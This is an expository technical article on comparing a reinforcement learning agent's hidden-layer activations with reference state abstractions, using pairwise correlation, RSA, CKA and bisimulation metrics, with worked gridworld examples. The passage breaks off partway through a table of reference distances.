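# Measuring how closely a reinforcement learning agent's hidden layers match a reference state abstraction

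## Hidden layers, state abstractions and comparison by pairs of states

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the agent is a neural network. It takes in a description of the current situation, passes it through several layers of artificial neurons, and outputs either an action or an estimate of what each action is worth. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. Training shapes them, and nobody specifies in advance what they should contain. This raises the question of which situations a trained network's hidden layers represent as similar, and whether the task allows an agent to treat those situations as alike.

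We can answer the second half of that question exactly from theory, at least for small tasks. The first half requires measurement, and most of the difficulty is in comparing the measurements with the theoretical answer.

### Tasks, agents and activations

Researchers usually model the task as a Markov decision process (MDP). *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) gives the standard definition, in which an MDP consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, the probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ after action $a$, a reward $R(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history.

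A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. The return from time $t$ is the discounted sum of rewards, $G_t = \sum_k \gamma^k r_{t+k}$, and the Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. $Q^*(s,a)$ is the Q-value under the best possible policy. Given $Q^*$, an agent can act optimally by choosing the action with the highest value in each state.

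DQN (deep Q-network) trains a network to estimate the Q-value of every action and takes the action with the highest estimate. PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts the policy directly and learns a value function only to make the adjustments less noisy. Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, classify DQN as a method that learns values and PPO as one that learns policies, a common distinction in the field.

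Whichever algorithm trained the network, each of the $D$ neurons in a given layer takes some value when the network receives a state, or the agent's observation in that state (a camera image, say). The list of these $D$ values is the hidden-layer representation of the state. The lists for $N$ states form a table with $N$ rows and $D$ columns.

Albers, Suau de Castro and Oliehoek (2021), in *Using Bisimulation Metrics to Analyze and Evaluate Latent State Representations*, give the example of a robot that learns to fight fires in a residential area and may learn that the colors of the houses do not matter. If so, its network maps two observations that differ only in house color to the same activations at some layer, and from that layer onward color cannot influence what the robot does.

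The robot could also succeed in a worse way. Its network might give a burning red house and a burning blue house unrelated patterns of activity and memorize the right action for each. In training, it would put out every fire and earn the same return as a robot whose network gives the two houses similar patterns. The two robots may only behave differently when they meet a house in a colour they haven't seen, such as green.

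This is why the usual evidence about an agent is not enough. Albers and colleagues point out that curves of return or Q-values during training do not show whether an agent has learned or merely memorized. Testing the agent in unfamiliar conditions helps somewhat, but they note that an agent that has largely memorized can do well there too. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) describe a related problem with agents that had to find food and avoid predators in a simulated landscape. For agents that could see only what lay in front of them, major differences in behavior were not apparent from final performance.

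Researchers often look inside the network with a t-SNE plot, which shows each activation vector as a dot on a plane and keeps neighbors together where possible. The plots are easy to read, and Albers and colleagues use them as supporting evidence, but they don't provide a numerical measure. To compare two networks, or one network at fifty points in training, researchers have to judge the plots by eye, relying on what they know about the task.

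### What an agent may ignore

A state abstraction is a function $\phi$ that maps each state of the task to an abstract state, usually mapping many states to the same one. Abel (2022), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a wide hallway with an exit at the far end. The agent's position has two coordinates, but only the distance along the hallway matters for deciding what to do, so $\phi$ can drop the sideways coordinate and treat each row of cells across the hallway as one state.

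Which states an agent may merge depends on what the merging must preserve. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) sorts the abstractions then in use into five levels, listed here from fine to coarse. $V^*(s)$ is the value of the best action in state $s$.

| What the abstraction preserves | Two states may share a group only if |
|---|---|
| The one-step model | for every action, $R(s_1,a)=R(s_2,a)$ and the chance of moving into each group is the same |
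| Q-values of all policies | $Q^\pi(s_1,a)=Q^\pi(s_2,a)$ for every action and every policy |
| Optimal Q-values | $Q^*(s_1,a)=Q^*(s_2,a)$ for every action |
| The best action and its value | the best action is the same and $V^*(s_1)=V^*(s_2)$ |
| The best action | the best action is the same |

The levels are nested, so any abstraction that meets one condition also meets all the conditions below it. Research on hidden layers mostly uses three of these levels.

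An abstraction that preserves the one-step model discards only details that never affect rewards or transitions between groups of states, such as house colors or the sideways coordinate in the hallway. States that it can merge are called bisimilar, and a bisimulation metric turns this yes-or-no relation into a distance.

A Q*-irrelevance abstraction, which preserves optimal Q-values, also discards how those values arise. For example, a task might have a single action and a discount factor of 0.9. From state A, the agent receives a reward of 0.9 and the task ends. From state B, it receives nothing now and a reward of 1 on the next step. Both states have a Q-value of 0.9, so the abstraction may merge them, even though predicting the next reward requires distinguishing them.

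An abstraction that preserves only the best action also discards the values. It can group a state one step from the goal with a state fifty steps away if "go left" is the best action in both.

In *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, Walsh, Li and Littman built a small grid world in which abstractions differ in which variables they keep. A state consists of two coordinates, X and Y, plus a Color and a Counter that can each take $d$ values. One action raises the Counter at a fixed cost of 1, and another raises the Color at a cost that grows with the current Color. An abstraction that preserves optimal Q-values can drop the Counter but has to keep the Color, because the Q-value of the color-raising action depends on it, even though a sensible agent wouldn't take that action. An abstraction that preserves only the best action and its value can also drop the Color, and one that preserves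 only the best action can drop everything but X. The number of combinations of Color and Counter that the agent must tell apart at each position is $d^2$ in the full state, $d$ under the first abstraction and 1 under the other two.

At each of the four finer levels, an agent that plans in the abstract task finds a policy that is also optimal in the real one. Walsh and colleagues report that this can fail at the coarsest level, which preserves only the best action, and that Q-learning, the basic algorithm behind DQN, can also settle on a bad policy there. An optimal policy still exists at that level, because all the states in a group share the same best action, but the agent may not find it. The abstract task Abel describes gives each group a weighted average of its members' rewards and transitions, and when the members differ greatly in value, these averages can make the wrong action look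 best.

Which states count as the same depends on the level of abstraction. A network that groups states by best action may perform its own task perfectly but discard information it would need if the rewards changed. A layer can match one level of abstraction poorly and another very well, so a researcher has to specify the reference abstraction before measuring the match.

### Why the comparison goes through pairs

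Lyle (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, suggests treating the features in a hidden layer as a state abstraction and the layers after it as the part that estimates values. This view is useful, but it doesn't work if taken literally. An abstraction either merges two states or does not, but activations are real numbers, and two different inputs will hardly ever produce exactly the same ones. By the strict definition, almost every hidden layer therefore merges nothing. It makes more sense to measure how close together the layer puts two states, compared with other pairs.

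A second obstacle is that no rule links a layer's individual neurons to an abstraction's groups. The abstraction supplies group labels, or distances between states, while the layer supplies, say, 50 activations per state. Neuron 17 in one network also doesn't correspond to neuron 17 in another, and *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) names this lack of a natural correspondence as a key challenge in analyzing hidden layers. Shuffling a layer's neurons, and the outgoing weights to match, reorders the activations but leaves the network's output unchanged. Rotating all the activation vectors also changes the activations but not the output, as long as the next layer's weights undo the rotation.

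Neither shuffling nor rotation changes the Euclidean (straight-line) distance between two states' activation vectors, as Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) explain in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*. Distances can also be compared between a layer and the reference. Both have a distance between state 3 and state 8, for example, even though the layer's comes from 50 activations and the reference's from rewards and transition probabilities.

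To compare a layer with the reference abstraction, we choose a set of states and compute two distances for every pair, one in the layer and one in the reference. We then summarize how well the two lists of distances agree.

If Abel's hallway is 3 cells wide and 10 long, it has 30 states and therefore $30 \times 29 / 2 = 435$ pairs of states. In 30 of these pairs, both cells lie in the same row and the reference distance is zero. For the other 405, a simple reference might set every distance to 1, meaning only that the two states are not equivalent, while a finer one would set each distance according to how much the two states differ in what they lead to.

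For the summary, Albers and colleagues use the ordinary Pearson correlation. Write $d_E(i,j)$ for the Euclidean distance between the activations of states $i$ and $j$, $d_B(i,j)$ for their distance in the reference, and a bar for the average over all pairs:

$$r = \frac{\sum_{i<j}\left(d_E(i,j)-\bar d_E\right)\left(d_B(i,j)-\bar d_B\right)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i<j}\left(d_E(i,j)-\bar d_E\right)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i<j}\left(d_B(i,j)-\bar d_B\right)^2}}$$

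The pairwise correlation $r$ equals 1 when distances in the layer increase exactly linearly with distances in the reference, and it is near 0 when the two have no linear relationship. Doubling every activation doubles every distance in the layer but does not change $r$.

### Similarity matrices, RSA and CKA

The idea is older than deep reinforcement learning, and much of its vocabulary comes from neuroscience. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced representational similarity analysis (RSA) in 2008 to solve a similar problem. As *Representational maps in the brain* recounts, they showed images of animate and inanimate objects to humans and monkeys and measured activity in the inferior temporal cortex, using brain scans in the humans and recordings from single cells in the monkeys. Points in a human scan can't be matched to individual monkey neurons, but each species yields a table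 of how differently the brain region responds to any two images, and these tables can be compared. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) write in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* that such a table captures "what distinctions between stimuli are emphasized". Researchers test a model of the brain region by comparing the table it predicts with the measured one. The procedure above is the same, with states in place of images and a reference abstraction in place of the brain model.

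The table is a representational similarity matrix (RSM). If $z_i$ is the activation vector of state $i$ and $s$ is any measure of how similar two vectors are, its entries are

$$S_{ij} = s(z_i, z_j).$$

Klabunde and colleagues let $s$ be a distance as well, since the two carry equivalent information. RSA takes the entries below the diagonal of each matrix, one per pair, strings them into a vector $v(S)$ of length $N(N-1)/2$, and compares the two vectors with a second measure:

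$$\mathrm{RSA}(S,S') = s_{\text{out}}\big(v(S),\,v(S')\big).$$

Kriegeskorte and colleagues used Pearson correlation to fill the matrices and Spearman correlation, which depends only on rank order, to compare them. The pairwise correlation of Albers and colleagues follows the same scheme, but fills the matrices with Euclidean distances and compares them using Pearson correlation. Rotating the activations leaves Euclidean distances unchanged but generally changes the Pearson correlation between two activation vectors, because Pearson correlation first subtracts each vector's average over neurons, and a rotation changes that average.

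An RSM can also be compared with a reference grouping without the second correlation. Halvagal and colleagues take the pairs of states that are equivalent under the grouping, for instance states with the same optimal action, and check whether their average similarity in the layer is higher than the average over all pairs.

The other widespread summary is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, brought to the comparison of neural networks. Let $K$ and $L$ be two similarity matrices over the same $n$ inputs, and let $H = I - \frac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\mathsf T}$ be the matrix that subtracts averages. Write $\tilde K = HKH$ and $\tilde L = HLH$ for the centered matrices. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) multiplies them entry by entry, adds up the products and divides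 by $(n-1)^2$. CKA then normalizes the result, and the divisor cancels:

$$\mathrm{HSIC}=\frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\sum_{i,j}\tilde K_{ij}\,\tilde L_{ij}, \qquad \mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\tilde K_{ij}\,\tilde L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\tilde K_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\tilde L_{ij}^2}}.$$

In geometric terms, CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two centered matrices when each is laid out as one long vector. It runs from 0 to 1. In the most common version similarity is the plain dot product, so that $K = XX^{\mathsf T}$ and $L = YY^{\mathsf T}$ for activation tables $X$ and $Y$ with centered columns, and the formula shortens to

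$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Nothing obliges $Y$ to come from a network. Give it one column per abstract state, with a 1 in the column to which each state belongs and 0 elsewhere, and before centering $YY^{\mathsf T}$ has a 1 for every pair that the abstraction merges and a 0 for every other pair. CKA then scores a hidden layer against an abstraction.

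CKA in this form is unchanged by rotations and overall scaling, but it changes when some directions in activation space are stretched more than others. Kornblith and colleagues give two reasons to keep this sensitivity, even though the next layer can undo any invertible stretching as easily as a rotation. First, they prove that a measure unchanged by every invertible linear transformation gives the same score to all representations whose rank equals the number of inputs, which can happen once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs. In a small reinforcement learning task, 30 hallway cells and a layer of 50 neurons would be enough to make such a measure useless. Second, they note that training by gradient descent is sensitive to the scale of different directions, so the stretching reflects something about what the network learned.

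*From Memories to Maps* (2025) applies kernel alignment to reinforcement learning with transformers (the type of network behind large language models) that learn a new environment from the experience in their input. The reference is a graph of which places connect to which, and the paper measures how closely the model's state representations align with it as the input grows longer, across 100 environments. The representations show no spatial structure at first but come to resemble the environment's layout as the model receives more experience, although no training objective required this. Alignment stays lower in tree-shaped mazes than in open grids.

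## Bisimulation metrics and other distances between states

Albers and colleagues take their reference distances from a bisimulation metric, which builds on the yes-or-no relation of bisimilarity.

### Bisimilar states

Givan, Dean and Greig published the definition for MDPs in 2003. Sort the states of a task into groups. The sorting is a bisimulation relation if any two states $s$ and $t$ in the same group satisfy, for every action $a$ and every group $C$,

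$$R(s,a)=R(t,a) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{s'\in C}P(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{s'\in C}P(s'\mid t,a).$$

These are the full conditions for preserving the one-step model. Two states are bisimilar if at least one grouping that meets them puts both states in the same group. Giving every state its own group always meets the conditions, so the useful grouping is the coarsest one that does.

The definition is circular, because checking whether two states belong together requires already knowing the groups. An algorithm can avoid this by starting with all states in one group. It splits the group wherever rewards differ, then keeps splitting any group whose members have different chances of moving into some group, until no more splits are needed. Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, adapted this kind of repeated splitting from older algorithms for shrinking automata,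 which are abstract machines that move between states.

Here is a task with five states and a single action:

| State | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | B |
| A′ | 0 | B |
| B | 0 | C |
| C | 1 | C |
| D | 0.25 | D |

Splitting the states by reward gives the groups {A, A′, B}, {C} and {D}. B transitions to {C}, while A and A′ transition to {A, A′, B}, so B splits off. A and A′ give the same reward and transition to the same group, so they are bisimilar. B, C and D each end up in their own group.

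The weakness of the relation is that it requires exact equality. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012; first appeared in 2004) shows this with a four-state task. In a simplified version, state $v$ gives a small reward while $s$, $t$ and $u$ give none, and both $u$ and $v$ lead only to themselves. The agent moves to $v$ with probability 0.50 from $s$ and 0.51 from $t$, and otherwise moves to $u$. The values of $s$ and $t$ are almost identical, but the two states are not bisimilar. If $v$ gave no reward, all four states would form one group, but any positive reward, however small, splits them into four groups.

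Transition probabilities are often estimated from data, and two estimates are almost never exactly equal. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020) report in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* that the exact bisimulation relation is generally impractical in continuous state spaces, and they train encoders to match a metric instead.

### The metric as a fixed point

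Ferns, Panangaden and Precup replaced the relation with a distance $d$ that satisfies

$$d(s,t)=\max_{a}\Big[c_R\,\big|R(s,a)-R(t,a)\big|+c_T\,W_d\big(P(\cdot\mid s,a),\,P(\cdot\mid t,a)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the difference in immediate reward. The second is the difference in where the action leads, and $W_d$ is the Kantorovich distance between the two distributions over next states, also known as the Wasserstein or earth mover's distance. To compute it, treat one distribution as supplies of probability sitting at various states and the other as demands. Moving an amount of probability from one state to another costs that amount times the distance $d$ between the two states, and $W_d$ is the cost of the cheapest plan that meets every demand:

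$$W_d(P,Q)=\min_{\ell\ge 0}\sum_{k,j}\ell_{kj}\,d(s_k,s_j)\quad\text{with}\quad \sum_j \ell_{kj}=P(s_k),\;\;\sum_k \ell_{kj}=Q(s_j).$$

For $s$ and $t$ in the four-state task, the optimal transport plan moves 0.01 of probability from $u$ to $v$ and leaves the rest in place. The rewards of $s$ and $t$ are equal, so $d(s,t)=0.01\,c_T\,d(u,v)$, which is appropriately tiny.

Because of the maximum over actions, a single action with different consequences is enough to separate two states, even if every other action does the same thing in both. The constants $c_R$ and $c_T$ weight immediate rewards against later differences. Ferns and colleagues scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and require $c_R+c_T\le 1$, which keeps all distances at or below 1. They suggest $c_T=\gamma$ and $c_R=1-\gamma$ as the natural choice. Many later papers use $c_R=1$ and $c_T=\gamma$, which multiplies every distance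 by the same number and so leaves the pairwise correlation unchanged.

Since $d$ appears on both sides of the equation, it is a fixed point, meaning that putting $d$ into the right-hand side gives $d$ again. Ferns and colleagues prove that the smallest such distance is zero exactly when two states are bisimilar. To find it, we set all distances to zero, compute the right-hand side for every pair of states, use the results as the new distances, and repeat.

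In the five-state task each state has one successor, so the Kantorovich term is the distance between the two successors. We set the discount factor to 0.5, which makes both constants 0.5. B and C differ by 1 in reward and both lead to C, so $d(B,C)=0.5\times 1+0.5\times 0=0.5$. A and B have the same reward but lead to B and C respectively, so $d(A,B)=0.5\times 0.5=0.25$. C and D each lead back to themselves, so their distance satisfies $d(C,D)=0.5\times 0.75+0.5\,d(C,D)$, which gives $d(C,D)=0.75$.

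The table shows the iteration and the difference in value for each pair of states. The state values are 0.5 for A, A′ and D, 1 for B, and 2 for C. A′ has the same distances as A.

| Pair | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Final distance | Difference in value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–A′ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A–B | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| B–C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| A–C | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
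| A–D | 0.125 | 0.188 | 0.281 | 0.375 | 0 |
| B–D | 0.125 | 0.313 | 0.406 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C–D | 0.375 | 0.563 | 0.656 | 0.75 | 1.5 |

The first round includes only differences in immediate reward, so the distance between A and B is still zero. The second round also includes differences one step later, which separates A and B. Distances to D keep rising gradually because D never reaches the same state as the others.

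### What the metric says about values

If $\gamma\le c_T$, the metric limits how much the optimal values of two states can differ:

$$c_R\,\big|V^*(s)-V^*(t)\big|\le d(s,t).$$

The proof is by induction on the rounds of the iteration. The bound holds at the start, when all values and distances are zero. Suppose it holds for the next states. Moving probability $p$ from $u$ to $v$ then changes the expected next value by at most $p\,d(u,v)/c_R$, so the total change is at most the average distance over which the transport plan moves probability, divided by $c_R$. The best values of two states can't differ by more than the largest difference, over actions, in reward plus discounted expected next value, so each round preserves the bound.

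States a small distance apart must have similar values, but states with similar values can be far apart. A and D both have a value of 0.5, since an agent starting in D receives 0.25 at every step, while one starting in A receives nothing for two steps and 1 at every step after that. They are not bisimilar, and the metric puts them 0.375 apart, further than A and B. A Q*-irrelevance abstraction would merge A and D, because with a single action the optimal Q-value equals the state's value.

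Without D, this difference between the two references disappears, because every bisimulation distance among A, A′, B and C is exactly half the difference in value. A hidden layer that encoded only value would then have a pairwise correlation of 1 with the bisimulation metric, and the score could not be used to tell which of the two the network had learned. Telling them apart requires a task with states like D, but a task with one goal and one reward may contain few or none.

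The distances also depend on the constants. With a discount factor of 0.5, A lies closer to D (0.375) than to C (0.75). If we raise the discount factor and $c_T$ to 0.9 and lower $c_R$ to 0.1, the distance from A to C falls to 0.19 and the distance from A to D rises to 0.655. This is reasonable, since with a higher discount factor, waiting two steps for a reward of 1 loses little value, while being stuck with 0.25 loses much more. A task therefore has no single bisimulation metric until we fix the constants, and a layer may match one version much better than another.

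Ferns and colleagues also use the metric to build smaller tasks by clustering all states within a distance $\varepsilon$ of a chosen seed state. The value of a cluster then differs from the value of any member by at most $2\varepsilon/(c_R(1-\gamma))$. With $\gamma=0.9$, $c_R=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the bound is 2, while no value can exceed 10. The guarantee is therefore rather loose when the discount factor is high, even for states that are very close under the metric.

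### What the metric costs

After $n$ rounds, no distance is off by more than $c_T^{\,n}$. Getting within 0.01 takes 7 rounds when $c_T=0.5$, 44 when it is 0.9 and 459 when it is 0.99. The bigger problem is the work in each round, which requires solving a transport problem for every pair of states and every action. In *MICo*, Castro, Kastner and colleagues (2021) estimate that in practice this work grows roughly as $|S|^5|A|$, which is about 24 million operations per action for 30 states and $10^{15}$ per action for 1,000 states.

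Computing the metric also requires the true transition probabilities. An agent usually has only sampled transitions, and Castro and colleagues point out that estimates of the metric from samples are generally biased.

Bisimulation metrics take much less computation in deterministic tasks. Castro (2019) proves in *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* that the Kantorovich term in these tasks always reduces to the distance between the two successor states, as it did in the five-state task. This makes small deterministic gridworlds convenient for measuring hidden layers.

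Ferns and colleagues offer a shortcut for other tasks. It first finds the bisimilar groups, which takes on the order of $|A||S|^3$ operations, and then applies the formula once, counting any two states from different groups as 1 apart in the transport problem. In a gridworld of 25 cells, the shortcut ran 100 to 10,000 times faster than the full metric. But it doesn't measure how much states differ beyond the next step. In the five-state task, it would put A and B 0.5 apart, the same as B and C. In the gridworld, at a discount factor of 0.9, clustering with the shortcut jumped from merging nothing to merging everything as the tolerance grew.

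Bisimulation metrics can still be used on large tasks in principle. *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012) extended the theory to infinite and continuous state spaces. But researchers have to approximate the metric in those spaces, so a weak match between a layer and the reference may come from the approximation.

### Distances tied to one policy

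Castro objects to the maximum over actions on other grounds and calls the metric pessimistic. It counts differences under every action, including those no sensible agent would take. It also compares actions by label. In Castro's example, two states both have an optimal value of $10K$, where $K$ is the size of a reward, but the best action is $a$ in one and $b$ in the other. The metric compares $a$ with $a$ and $b$ with $b$, so it places the states $10K$ apart. Since $K$ can be any size, states of equal value can be arbitrarily far apart.

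His alternative, the on-policy bisimulation metric, compares only what happens when the agent follows a given policy $\pi$. Let $R^\pi_s$ be the average reward in state $s$ under $\pi$ and $P^\pi_s$ the resulting distribution over next states. Then

$$d^\pi(s,t)=\big|R^\pi_s-R^\pi_t\big|+\gamma\,W_{d^\pi}\big(P^\pi_s,P^\pi_t\big).$$

The distance $d^\pi$ does not take a maximum over actions or use action labels. It bounds the difference in value between two states under the policy $\pi$, $|V^\pi(s)-V^\pi(t)|\le d^\pi(s,t)$. The ordinary metric guarantees such a bound only for optimal values, and Castro and colleagues construct a task in which the difference in value under another policy exceeds the ordinary distance.

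The on-policy metric merges states that differ only in actions the policy never takes. To see this, suppose the five-state task has a second action that does the same as the first everywhere except in A′, where it leads to D instead of B, still with reward 0. The ordinary metric now separates A from A′ by $0.5\times d(B,D)=0.25$, the same as the distance between A and B. The best policy never takes the new action in A′, because D is worth less than B, so the on-policy distance between A and A′ under that policy is still 0. Under a policy that picks each action with probability 0.5, half of the probability has to move from B to D, so the distance is 0.125 with the same constants.

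Whether this is an improvement depends on the question. An agent that treats A and A′ alike loses nothing as long as it keeps to its policy, but it cannot tell which of the two states has an exit to D, and that would matter if D started to give high rewards. The reference also changes during training because the policy does, so a rising score could mean that either the layer or the reference has moved closer to the other.

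### Random outcomes and non-zero self-distance

The on-policy metric still requires a transport problem for each pair. Castro and colleagues avoid it with the MICo distance, short for "matching under independent couplings". Instead of searching for the cheapest plan, it draws the next state of each member of the pair independently and averages:

$$U^\pi(x,y)=\big|R^\pi_x-R^\pi_y\big|+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim P^\pi_x,\;y'\sim P^\pi_y}\big[U^\pi(x',y')\big].$$

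This has the same form as a policy's value equation in an enlarged task whose states are pairs of the original states and whose reward is the difference in rewards, so standard methods for learning values from samples apply. The total work falls to the order of $|S|^4$ per round and does not depend on the number of actions. In the original five-state task, which is deterministic and has only one action, the MICo distance and the on-policy metric are the same. Both are twice the ordinary metric because they weight the reward term by 1 instead of 0.5.

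The difference appears when transitions are random. Castro and colleagues give an example with two states, $x$ and $y$. State $x$ gives a reward of 1 and then leads to $x$ or $y$ with equal probability, while $y$ gives no reward and always leads back to itself. With a discount factor of 0.9, the MICo distance between $x$ and $y$ is 1.82, and the distance from $x$ to itself is 1.06. The distance from $x$ to itself is not zero because MICo, by definition, averages over two independent copies of the agent, which can move to different states at the first step even when both start in $x$.

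A non-zero self-distance is awkward for a reference, since the Euclidean distance from an activation vector to itself is always zero. It also means that two perfectly interchangeable states can be far apart. If we added an exact duplicate of $x$ to the task, the on-policy metric would put the two at distance 0 and MICo at 1.06. Castro and colleagues correct for this with a reduced distance that subtracts half of each state's self-distance:

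$$\Pi U^\pi(x,y)=U^\pi(x,y)-\tfrac12 U^\pi(x,x)-\tfrac12 U^\pi(y,y).$$

The duplicates are now at distance 0, but the reduced distance no longer bounds the difference in value, as $U^\pi$ does. The reduced distance between $x$ and $y$ is 1.29, while their values differ by 1.82. Violations like this may not matter much in practice. In randomly generated tasks, Castro and colleagues found that the reduced distance was on average larger than the difference in value, and closer to it than the on-policy metric was. Features built from the reduced distance also predicted values in a four-room gridworld about as well as features built from the on-policy metric.

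Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, raise a different objection, to the reward term of the on-policy metric. The metric averages the rewards in each state before comparing them, which can hide differences. Their example has three states. In $s_1$, the policy chooses at random between an action that gives a reward of 0 and stays in $s_1$ and one that gives a reward of 1 and leads to $s_3$. In $s_2$, it does the same, but a different action gives the reward of 1. State $s_3$ always gives a reward of 0.5 and leads back to itself. The average reward from all three states is 0.5 at the current step and every later one, so the on-policy metric merges them, although the policy acts differently in each.

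The paper's remedy is to take the difference before averaging, so the reward term becomes the expected value of $|R(s,a)-R(t,b)|$, with $a$ and $b$ drawn independently from the policy's choices in the two states. With the stated rewards, this separates $s_1$ from $s_2$ by a distance of $4/((2-\gamma)(4-\gamma))$, or 0.76 at a discount factor of 0.5. (The paper's appendix gives half of this, because the derivation uses ½ in place of the reward of 1.) But the same equations put $s_1$ exactly as far from itself as from $s_2$, so the distance reflects how random the rewards are and doesn't identify the two states as different. It also puts $s_1$ closer to $s_3$, at 0.67, than to itself.

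The criticism still applies when the reference is meant to capture everything an agent could predict about its rewards, including how they vary around their average. A reference meant to capture values can ignore that variation, because expected return doesn't depend on it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues report better performance from agents trained with the revised distance, but they also let the weights on rewards and next states change during training. Better performance also doesn't make the distance a better standard for judging agents trained without it.

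### Mirror images

A bisimulation relation cannot capture a symmetry that swaps actions. Halvagal and colleagues illustrate this with a two-by-two gridworld. The agent can move up, down, left or right, and only the goal in the top-right corner gives a reward. The agent has to go up from the bottom-right cell and right from the top-left cell. Reflecting the grid across the diagonal through the goal swaps these two cells and the actions they require.

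These two cells are not bisimilar. Moving up reaches the goal from the bottom-right cell but hits a wall from the top-left one, so the same action earns a reward in only one of them. If reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, the bisimulation metric puts the cells at least $c_R$ apart. Grouping by best action also separates them, as does a Q*-irrelevance abstraction, which also compares values action by action.

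An MDP homomorphism can merge them because it relabels actions along with states. For a symmetry, this takes a map $g_s$ on states and a map $g_a$ on actions that together leave the task unchanged:

$$P\big(g_s(s')\mid g_s(s),g_a(a)\big)=P(s'\mid s,a),\qquad R\big(g_s(s),g_a(a)\big)=R(s,a).$$

The map $g_s$ swaps the bottom-right and top-left cells and leaves the other two in place, while $g_a$ swaps up with right and down with left. The smaller task has three states: the start corner, the merged pair and the goal. A table of Q-values has 16 entries for the original grid but needs only 8 for the smaller task, and half of those are for moves into a wall. A solution to the smaller task translates back into one for the full grid if the agent keeps track of which way to translate the actions.

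That proviso limits how well a hidden layer can match this reference. If a layer gave the two mirror-image cells the same activations, the agent could not go up in one and right in the other. A successful agent can therefore represent mirror images as similar but not identical, unless information about orientation reaches the output by another route. The same limit applies to the on-policy metric, which puts the two cells at distance 0 because the best policy leads straight from each to the goal for the same reward.

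A homomorphism, like the original bisimulation relation, either merges two states or keeps them separate. In 2009, Taylor, Precup and Panangaden turned the idea into a distance, the lax bisimulation metric, which lets an action in one state correspond to a differently labeled action in the other. This metric gives distance 0 to the pair of states in Castro's example. Castro notes that it is still pessimistic because it counts actions the agent would never take.

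### What a reference assumes the agent should know

Comparing a hidden layer with the ordinary bisimulation metric assumes that the agent should represent the consequences of every action, including those it would never take. Albers (2020) defends this choice in *Learning What to Attend to*. The coarsest grouping of states that satisfies the bisimulation conditions is the smallest representation from which an agent can still predict its reward and its next group, and those predictions are enough to find an optimal policy. This grouping also stays useful when the rewards or transitions change, as long as the new task doesn't depend on features that were irrelevant in the old one.

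Albers also warns that the grouping may make more distinctions than the finished policy needs, and that in very large tasks it may contain too many states to learn. When memory is limited and the agent will never face a changed task, a coarser representation may be better. Echchahed and Castro describe the same tension in representations generally, where too much information slows learning and too little prevents the agent from reaching an optimal policy. A low score against the bisimulation metric may therefore mean that the agent failed to learn the structure of its task or that it discarded information it didn't need. An on-policy metric penalizes an agent less for discarding such information.

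All the distances in this section also start from rewards. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric*, discuss what follows when rewards are rare. No two states can be further apart under the on-policy metric than

$$\frac{c_R}{1-c_T}\,\max_{s,t}\big|R^\pi_s-R^\pi_t\big|,$$

so if the policy never meets a reward, every distance is zero. The pairwise correlation is then undefined, because the reference no longer varies. An agent that had wandered through a maze and learned its entire layout before anyone placed a reward in it would, by this standard, have learned nothing worth representing.

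## Correlating hidden-layer distances with a bisimulation metric in a gridworld

Albers and colleagues used the ordinary bisimulation metric to track what a DQN's hidden layer learns. After each training episode, they computed the correlation between hidden-layer distances and bisimulation distances over all pairs of states in a small gridworld. This correlation, which measures how well the layer matches the reference, rises early in training and then falls while the agent is still improving at the task.

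### One formula, several references

For the $n=|S|(|S|-1)/2$ pairs of states, the pairwise correlation can be written in a form that is easier to compute by hand:

$$r=\frac{\sum d_E\,d_B-n\,\bar d_E\,\bar d_B}{\sqrt{\sum d_E^2-n\,\bar d_E^2}\;\sqrt{\sum d_B^2-n\,\bar d_B^2}}.$$

Here $d_E$ is the distance between two states in the layer, $d_B$ is their distance in the reference, and each sum runs over all pairs of states. Changing $d_B$ changes what the score measures. The paper uses the first three references below, and the fourth appears in Albers's thesis, which the paper builds on.

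| Score | Reference distance between $s$ and $t$ | What a high value indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Bisimulation score | the bisimulation metric $d(s,t)$ | distances follow differences in rewards and in what comes later |
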